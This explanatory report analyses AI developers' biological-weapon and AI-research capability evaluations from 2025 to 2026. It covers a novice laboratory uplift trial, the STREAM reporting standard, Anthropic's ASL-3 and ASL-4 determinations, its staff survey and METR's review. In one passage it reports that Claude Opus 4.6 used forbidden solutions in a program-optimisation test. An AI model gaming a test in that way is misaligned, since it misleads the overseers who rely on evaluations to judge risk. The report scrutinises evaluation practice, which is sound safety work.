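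The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Two foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

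The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants had to measure liquids accurately with a pipette, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

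The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives all the success rates, with one-sided p-values.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
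| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

Cell culture comes closest to showing a clear effect. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). However, the researchers did not correct for the number of tasks because they considered each one a test of a separate skill. The Bonferroni correction that Marcus and OpenAI had argued about would lower the significance threshold to 0.01 for five tasks, and this result would no longer be significant.

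Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. Many of the differences were small, though, and the steps depend on one another, so the 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be.

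The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, but far fewer in either group did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result still counts against a very large uplift in the summer of 2025.

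The trial provides some evidence for each side of the tacit-knowledge dispute. Two results favour Brent and McKelvey. Over half of the internet group kept human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, which biologists usually learn to do from a mentor, and five people with no AI and almost no training completed all three central tasks. But more than nine in ten people failed at least one of those tasks, with or without AI, which favours the sceptics.

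For DNA assembly, participants had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could fix this failure, because it came from wrong information rather than a lack of manual skill. Other failures may be harder to fix. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. People in the AI group also thought less of the models' help as the weeks went on, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

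### From written tests to the laboratory, and to newer models

A second study, done on computers, got very different results with the same generation of models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming tasks relevant to biological weapons. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices were meant to have ample time.

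The uplift was about fourfold on the computer and about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The two ranges only just fail to overlap, and accuracy on questions is not the same as success at a bench. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that a developer who infers laboratory danger directly from written scores will overestimate it. For example, METR (2026) noted in a post by one of the trial's researchers that the models available to the novices in the laboratory included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on a virology test of troubleshooting in their own specialties.

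The trial can't rule out dangerous uplift from the models of late 2026. Most of the testing took place before GPT-5 came out, and participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people are getting more practice at using models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which means the novices were missing much of what the models could do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Uplift could therefore increase as people learn to use the same models better.

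The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that testing newer models would not change. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, and each of these steps would make an attack harder. But participants worked only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks.

Even a perfect trial would not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold while the thresholds are so vague. Hong and colleagues found a 1.4-fold increase and call it "modest", but a company worried about thousands of deaths could reasonably call it "significant".

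### The STREAM reporting standard

Outsiders can only argue about whether a test resembles the danger if the developer describes the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published a standard for such descriptions in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test concerns, which results would rule the capability in or out, and an example question
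- how the developer built and marked the test
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- how the results led to the conclusion, what would have changed it, and whether anyone disagreed

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement instead. This answers part of the argument for secrecy, since a company can keep a test question secret without asking the public to trust it entirely.

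In October 2025, three of the standard's authors applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for OpenAI's long written questions. The Claude 4 report reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The reviewers found that the best practices from all three reports combined at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully, so each company could improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others.

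No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which Stein-Perlman had asked for in June.

Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. When the reviewers added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts' virology score came from a harder version of the questions. By Google's own reasoning, the tests could help rule out dangerous capabilities only if the model did badly on them, so these scores gave Google no grounds for ruling them out.

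The format of the virology test affected how o3 compared with the older o1. OpenAI asked for the single correct answer to each question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later required models to pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, because SecureBio published it after the report came out.

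The standard appeared after all three reports, so the scores don't show that any company ignored it. The reviewers sent each company's safety team a draft of its assessment and considered their objections before finalizing the scores. They acknowledged that reasonable people could score some items differently.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a test that provides little evidence about weapons. The first version scores only benchmarks, not uplift trials or expert questioning of the models. It offers only preliminary guidance on reporting uplift trials, which come closer to measuring the danger than any set of questions.

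## From "the model cannot" to "we cannot rule it out": May to November 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold for them. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need" for the protections. It calls them a precaution and says Anthropic might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the model as "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky.

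Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and that some of the outside experts who probed it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But after releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February, the company had already decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not the tests required them, so that it would be ready and could improve the protections through use. The protections on Opus 4 partly reflect that earlier decision, so they are weaker evidence of the model's ability than they seem.

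According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that the company had not found to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, even if the company was unsure whether the model had reached it.

Three other developers took a similar position within about three months, as Stein-Perlman recorded in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

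| Developer | Models | Date (2025) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | July and August | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August | Possibly dangerous for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August, after a July release | Possibly dangerous for biological or chemical weapons |

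All four companies limited the concern to extremists and did not think their models would give states a similar boost. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had outside experts grade eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the evidence it gave them helps distinguish the four companies' positions. The institute recorded that OpenAI "treated" GPT-5 as High, which describes how OpenAI handles the model rather than what it found. It recorded no classification of Grok 4 under xAI's own policy. It listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as still below Google's alert threshold, so the new position applied to Deep Think and not to Google's models in general.

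### Where the burden of proof went

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, or because safeguards would stop people from using that capability. Suppose p is the probability that the model has the capability, and q is the probability that a determined attacker gets past the safeguards. If the two events are independent, the attacker gets dangerous help with probability p × q. To rule out the capability, the developer has to show that p is small. Under a precautionary determination, the developer assumes that p is 1 and has to show that q is small instead.

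For example, a company might use weak biology tests to estimate p at 20%, and have good evidence that q is 5%, which would put the attacker's chance at 1%. The 20% could be badly wrong, but the chance can't be higher than 5% whatever the true value of p. This limit is useful when the tests are as hard to interpret as the biology tests of 2025. If q is 60%, though, treating the model as dangerous has achieved little. The company therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards, and Anthropic published a separate report arguing that its own met the ASL-3 standard.

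A developer that adopts stricter safeguards as a precaution still has to rule out that the model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed it to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 only after determining that the model did not need ASL-4.

Stein-Perlman examined the new claims in August 2025. To keep a dangerous model from extremists, a company has to prevent both misuse through its own service and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. On misuse, he thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that it worked, though neither had made a complete case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests even when users tried to trick it, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model did not refuse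 direct requests about a chemical weapon. He allowed that xAI might have deliberately given its safeguards a narrower purpose.

He was more critical of the companies' protection against theft. He considered level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale appropriate for the models of 2025. Google DeepMind claimed level 2, which he found believable but too low. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not name the attackers it could keep out, and he guessed it was slightly above level 2. He found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers very implausible.

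Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's claim to withstand organised criminals would have been adequate if true. However, the claim excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights, and many outsiders could get in by hacking an insider. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed that it could not have met the standard without it.

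These are one analyst's judgements based on public documents, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But a company that asks the public to rely on its safeguards while disclosing almost nothing about them has only replaced one unsupported claim with another. This criticism applies much more to Google DeepMind and xAI than to Anthropic.

Precautions also inconvenience legitimate users. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Kaj_Sotala described Claude Opus stopping partway through an answer about a fictional galactic empire, and guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filters.

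### The benchmark that counted again

Critics also accused Anthropic of changing its standards. The clearest example concerns four parts of LAB-Bench, among them ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. In the February 2025 system card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". In May, Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same four parts and used the same threshold, human-level scores on all four. Stein-Perlman pointed out in June that Anthropic had not mentioned discarding the benchmark in February.

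Opus 4 reached human level on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, which tests reading scientific figures. That weakness alone kept it below the revived threshold. The omission probably didn't change any decision, since Opus 4 got the stricter protections anyway and Anthropic never said that LAB-Bench had mattered for Sonnet 4. Still, a reader of the May card would naturally take the result as evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe, though Anthropic had already said the benchmark could not provide such evidence.

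Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon also changed. In February, Anthropic had specified in advance that an average score of 80% among people using Claude would indicate ASL-3 capability. In May it listed only thresholds for uplift. Deloitte, which graded the plans, had also updated its marking scheme, cutting Sonnet 3.7's uplift from about 2.1 times to 1.53 times. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times is higher than Sonnet 3.7's revised figure but lower than its original one. Anthropic disclosed the new scheme, which may well be better, but the change makes a fixed threshold such as 2.8 times hard to interpret.

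Even justified changes can bias the evidence. When asked to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% threshold that Sonnet 3.7 had narrowly missed. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out. This was the right conclusion, but if a developer retires each test that a model passes and keeps the ones it fails, the remaining tests will always favour a rule-out.

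*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from May 2025, objected that Anthropic had changed its 2023 commitment to define its ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had, and whether the difference meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its promise.

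Anthropic had set ASL-4 thresholds by then and tested Opus 4 against them, but the commenter's question is still a good one. The protections are the same in both cases, but a promise that depends on a model reaching ASL-3 may never take effect if the company never decides whether the model has.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the next thresholds

By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the case for ASL-3 was much stronger. The model scored 85% and 91% on the two pathogen-acquisition tests, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger. It was harder to tell whether the model had crossed the next two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4. AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. CBRN-4 is the ability to raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

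Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 crossed neither threshold, but added that confidently ruling them out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Its results show why.

| Threshold | Test | Line or human baseline | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| AI R&D-4 | Speeding up a low-level program | 100 times | 252 times (best run) |
| AI R&D-4 | Speeding up language model training | 4 times | 16.5 times |
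| AI R&D-4 | Writing a compiler (complex tests) | 90% | 69% |
| CBRN-4 | Uplift for experts planning to reconstruct a virus | More than 2 times | 1.97 times |
| CBRN-4 | Critical errors in those experts' plans | Fewer than 4.5 of 18 | 5.8 |
| CBRN-4 | Six computational biology tasks | One line per task | Crossed 3 |
| CBRN-4 | Basic bioinformatics | 62% (experts) | 73% |

Anthropic had set the 0.6 threshold so that a lower score would rule out AI R&D-4 and a higher one would call for closer scrutiny. It based that scrutiny on general impressions of the model and a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. Half of those surveyed said Opus 4.5 had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

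Anthropic was also reassured that the model had "just barely" reached its thresholds. This was true of the 0.604 result, but the model far exceeded the thresholds on the two speed-up tasks. Anthropic's better argument was that all these tasks are short, while a junior researcher has to work independently for weeks, communicate with colleagues and notice when a project is going wrong. Anthropic conceded that a model with highly effective software around it might not be very far from the threshold.

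Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the model's own aims did not pose an unacceptable risk. To avoid further close calls about this threshold, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As in biology, this was a shift from proving that a capability is absent to arguing that the model is safe anyway. The tests had not clearly ruled out that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, but instead of a full written argument, Anthropic provided only a preliminary audit and a statement that it could make a strong case if it tried. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report for Claude Opus 4.6, whose rule-out relied on another staff survey.

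The biology result was even closer to the line. In the virus trial, experts with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97 times, which implies that experts with only the internet scored about 33.9%. Reaching the line, a doubling, would have taken 67.8%. A trial with human participants can hardly measure a difference of one percentage point. The critical errors in the plans are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because a single one would probably ruin a plan and these plans had nearly six on average. Anthropic called its lines highly conservative for this reason and said it might revise them. Revising them would be sensible but would also invite the complaint about shifting standards.

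Anthropic was inconsistent about how sure it was. In its conclusions, it wrote that the CBRN-4 rule-out was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had limited access to information about state weapons programmes, but later in the same card it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from that threshold. An almost identical sentence had appeared in the May card, so Anthropic may simply have failed to update it. Anthropic also wrote in its summary that the model was below the rule-out threshold for the computational biology tasks, although the model had crossed that threshold on three of the six. An outside expert found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, could produce some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats, which Anthropic called a preliminary warning sign.

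*Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, a blog post on dave.engineer, makes fun of the determination and singles out the "However" that followed it. The post notes that a model could significantly help a state build advanced weapons and still fall below CBRN-4, as long as it didn't raise the state to the first tier. It also hints that shareholders might have influenced a decision that the benchmarks alone couldn't settle. The point about the threshold is fair, though a model below it still has ASL-3 protections. No evidence supports the hint about shareholders. The post also doesn't clearly separate the two decisions, since the staff survey concerned AI research, while the biology finding relied on the virus trial and expert testing.

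### How much doubt is enough

The case for precaution is that the developer claims no more than the evidence supports. When models outscore specialists on written tests and nobody knows how much that helps a novice in a laboratory, "we don't know" is more accurate than "dangerous" or "safe". Ho and Berg had defended the decision on Opus 4 on similar grounds. Developers can also reverse a precaution, but they may discover that they wrongly ruled out a risk only after somebody has used the model to do harm.

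The objection is that some doubt always remains, so "we cannot rule it out" is informative only if the developer says how much doubt it will accept. Anthropic's decisions suggest this amount varied. In February, it wrote that Sonnet 3.7's score of 69.7% on a pathogen-acquisition test could not, by itself, conclusively rule out ASL-3 danger, but it released the model under ASL-2. In May, it applied stricter protections to Opus 4 because of doubts about the model. In November, it was less sure than it wanted to be about CBRN-4 but did not add the next set of protections.

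Other evidence differed between these cases, so the decisions may all have been reasonable. But the measures that caution would require differed too. Anthropic had already prepared the ASL-3 protections when it expressed doubt about Opus 4, whereas ASL-4 called for security against states, which Stein-Perlman thought no company was on track to achieve in time. A developer can more easily admit doubt when it is ready to take the measures that follow. This pattern doesn't show that the difficulty of those measures influenced the biology finding, and it explains the AI research finding less well, because crossing that threshold would mainly have required a written argument.

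The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index criticised this kind of vagueness across the industry, reporting that most thresholds were qualitative, vague or unconnected to measurable risk. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety policies, and xAI a D+. It covered evidence collected up to November 8, before the release of Opus 4.5. The index urged Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative ones. One of its experts also thought Anthropic's AI research threshold was too high, because developers may not be good enough at drawing out a model's abilities to notice when it reaches that threshold.

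The grades average the opinions of a small panel that worked from public documents and company survey answers, so the criticisms are more useful than the grades. The index's claim that no company had run a human uplift trial is true of the latest models it covered, but not of Opus 4 in May. xAI's policy contained quantitative thresholds, but the experts could not see how crossing one would affect a release, so numbers alone would not fix the problem.

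A precautionary determination lacks a stated level of doubt. Anthropic has written that its best estimates of real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model, so it may already have most of what it needs to state one. It could, for example, commit to stronger protections whenever it estimates a greater than 10% chance that an AI model has crossed a threshold, and publish its estimate for each model. Outsiders could still dispute the estimates, but they could check whether the company had applied the same standard in February, May and November.

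## Claude Opus 4.6: a determination resting on sixteen staff answers

In February 2026, Anthropic determined, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Three months later, METR, which had seen the survey questions, agreed that the danger from automated research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

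The threshold was AI R&D-4, the full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work. Anthropic called it a very high threshold and had already applied it to Opus 4.5 in November.

### Why the automated tests no longer helped

Anthropic had built its own research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do a junior researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The table gives its best results and Anthropic's estimate of how much expert work each reference score represented.

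| Task | Reference score | Expert work it represents | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 300 times | About 40 hours | 427 times |
| Speeding up language model training | 4 times | 4–8 hours | 34 times |
| Building tools that help a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 22 |
| Forecasting, medium version (lower is better) | 5.8 | 8 hours | 5.76 |
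| Writing a compiler (complex tests) | 90% | 40 hours | 66% |

Four of the six reference scores represent a day's work or less. The other two represent a full working week, and the model reached one of them. It also failed a harder version of the forecasting task. On the scaled-down research projects it scored 0.612, again just above the 0.6 rule-out threshold. Passing such tests doesn't show that a model can do a job that lasts for months, but it means a developer can no longer cite them as evidence that the model can't. Anthropic described most of the tests as saturated and planned to drop them.

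Opus 4.6 reached the 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Its best result with the standard scaffold was 190-fold. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that the tools limited the model's performance more than any basic limit of the model did. This made the rule-out harder to defend, because it depended on what Opus 4.6 could do after further improvements to its tools, and one improvement had already more than doubled its best result on one task.

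The speed-up is still a best result on one narrow task with a goal that a computer can measure, and Anthropic ran each of its tests 30 times. Anthropic also caught the model using forbidden solutions in two parts of a program-optimisation test. On a set of 45 real software problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 over repeated trials, just short of the 22.5 that Anthropic required. That test was for a lower threshold, yet the model passed most of the tests for a higher one. Either Anthropic had misjudged which tests were harder, or its use of best scores made the model look stronger on the harder ones.

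Anthropic wrote that its case for placing the model below the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it did not know how far below the model was. It expected that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

### What the sixteen employees answered

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area, with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. So nearly a third at first gave an answer that would put the model over the threshold or within three months of it.

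Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

Outsiders know about the original split of 11, 3 and 2 because Anthropic published it. But near the front of the system card, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate entry-level work with current or near-future tools. A few sentences later, it wrote that some of them felt the model already could with "sufficiently powerful" tools. Both statements can be true only if those staff had in mind tools more than three months away.

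Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count against a rule-out. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" about a model that had crossed the threshold. The survey for Opus 4.5 had mostly covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. Because both points are fair, a change in the answers between November and February could come from the model or from the sample.

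The employees' comments are better evidence than their votes. Employees reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, lost track of large codebases and was poor at revising a plan when it learned something new. Some said it could finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day, with some guidance. Anthropic also reviewed its staff's use of the model and found many real research tasks that it had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even one such task that the model repeatedly fails is better evidence about full automation than an employee's guess about the next three months. However, Anthropic did not say how many of these tasks it found or give any examples.

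In early February, it made little difference whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic already applied ASL-3 security to the model and published a report on its sabotage risk, which was the written argument that crossing the threshold would have required. The survey became more important later that month, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and published its first risk report under the new version.

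Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey to support a much broader claim. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore "very low". For this category of risk, the argument relied entirely on the model's limited ability, with no safeguard to back it up as the sabotage report had backed up the earlier determination.

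### "The process Anthropic uses is breaking down"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models and their system cards on his blog, wrote about the determination within days of the release. In his review, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he concluded that Anthropic had been right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for a future Opus 5. He wrote that the model was passing one test after another, and that Anthropic responded by surveying its staff and letting leadership decide based on general impressions.

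He agreed with the conclusion because he took the automated tests more seriously than Anthropic did. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the cutoff on some and somewhat below it on others, which suggested to him that the model was close to the threshold but had not reached it. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the results that were far above the cutoff, such as the 34-fold speed-up of model training.

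Mowshowitz objected mainly to the 50% in Anthropic's question. He thought that even a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold should have been enough to treat it as having done so, because someone who gives that estimate has not ruled it out. He also doubted that most employees would give a figure above 50% for the first model that really did cross the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time supports his objection, because a model with a 40% chance of having reached a threshold is hardly "sufficiently far below" it.

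Mowshowitz also wondered whether the follow-up conversations amounted to reminding five people how important it was not to answer yes. He had no evidence of this and was relying on Anthropic's short public description. He hoped that everyone who gave an opinion had known about the experimental scaffold.

He quoted harsher critics. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, called the reliance on the survey "crazy" and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. He may be right about the 2023 policy, but the version that applied in February did not require a pause for a model at AI R&D-4. It required only the security measures and the written argument. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, called the situation "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for Anthropic, because nobody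 was putting real pressure on it or its competitors to do better.

On biology, Mowshowitz accepted that the published results justified staying at ASL-3 but found them odd. Opus 4.6 had improved on most harmless biology tasks and, for the first time, crossed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks. Yet experts who used it to plan how to reconstruct a virus scored lower than those who had used Opus 4.5. He asked why only the dangerous test showed no progress. Anthropic disclosed that the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the work while the earlier group had four, which may partly explain the result.

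After consulting experts, Anthropic also changed the warning threshold for that trial. An average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, had counted as a warning sign, and the new threshold was 1.8. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change did not affect this result. It would affect a later model whose users averaged three errors, for example, because that would have been a warning sign only under the old threshold.

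### What METR saw and how it graded the argument

METR's review, published on May 8, 2026, covered only the part of the risk report on automated research, and only for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, and it reused some of the confidential material from that work for the May review.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic shared for the new review. A small METR team received the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. From the earlier review, it also had answers to more than two dozen questions, along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report. The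 team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep this material private.

METR graded each main claim separately for the quality of its reasoning and the clarity of its evidence, then said whether it agreed with the claim. These grades are from the updated version of the review, which accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

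| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
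| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |

METR found no "critical" issues, but it calls an issue critical only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Because METR had other reasons to accept the conclusion, even severe flaws in the argument for it would have been very unlikely to count as critical. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

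### An answer that could mean 2% or 40%

The lowest estimate employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant issue because that answer covers any risk from 0% to 50%.

All 16 employees would choose "unlikely" whether they privately put the chance at 2% or at 40%. Anthropic would publish the same result in both cases, although the average estimate would be 20 times as high in the second. The answers would also be unanimous if eight people put the chance at 1% and eight at 49%, for an average of 25%. Having 16 such answers instead of one doesn't narrow the range, because everyone who chooses "under 50%" could still be thinking 40%.

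A company can reasonably call a risk very low at 2%, but not at 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

A finer scale would only help if people can tell such probabilities apart, and METR doubted this as well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had shown that people are poor at judging what AI does for their own work. METR was especially sceptical of estimates of what a model could do with better tools when the respondent had not used it much. Answers to another survey question give some support to this doubt. Employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%, a range probably too wide to be explained by differences in their jobs.

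Employees' poor judgement could distort the result in either direction. If they tend to overrate the model, their doubts about it are more convincing. METR argued only that the survey can't support a claim as strong as "very low". Write-in percentages would at least have separated employees who were almost certain the answer was no from those who leaned slightly that way.

METR regarded the sample size as a minor issue. Even if the 0 of 16 result was correct and the sample was random, as many as one in six of Anthropic's technical staff might have answered yes after a follow-up. If 17% would have done so, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

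### The wording, the follow-ups and the missing answer

Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question appeared in a table labelled as covering capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought that the title and opening could make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that favoured a rule-out, and that the table's label could anchor them to a low view of the model. It rated this a minor issue, which seems right. Telling people why they are answering a question is normal, and five of the 16 still gave an answer that did not favour a rule-out. The label is harder to defend, because it implies an answer to the question beneath it.

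METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. It noted that employees may feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form, but nothing in the summaries it received suggested strong pressure.

The follow-up would have been biased even if nobody had felt any pressure. Anthropic checked the five worrying answers for misunderstandings but not the 11 reassuring ones, so the number of yes answers could only fall. Suppose two people had said yes because they imagined an easier threshold, and two had said no because they imagined the model with only its current tools. If Anthropic had contacted everyone, these mistakes would have cancelled out and the count would have stayed at five. Contacting only those who said yes would have reduced it to three. Contacting all 16 would have taken little extra time.

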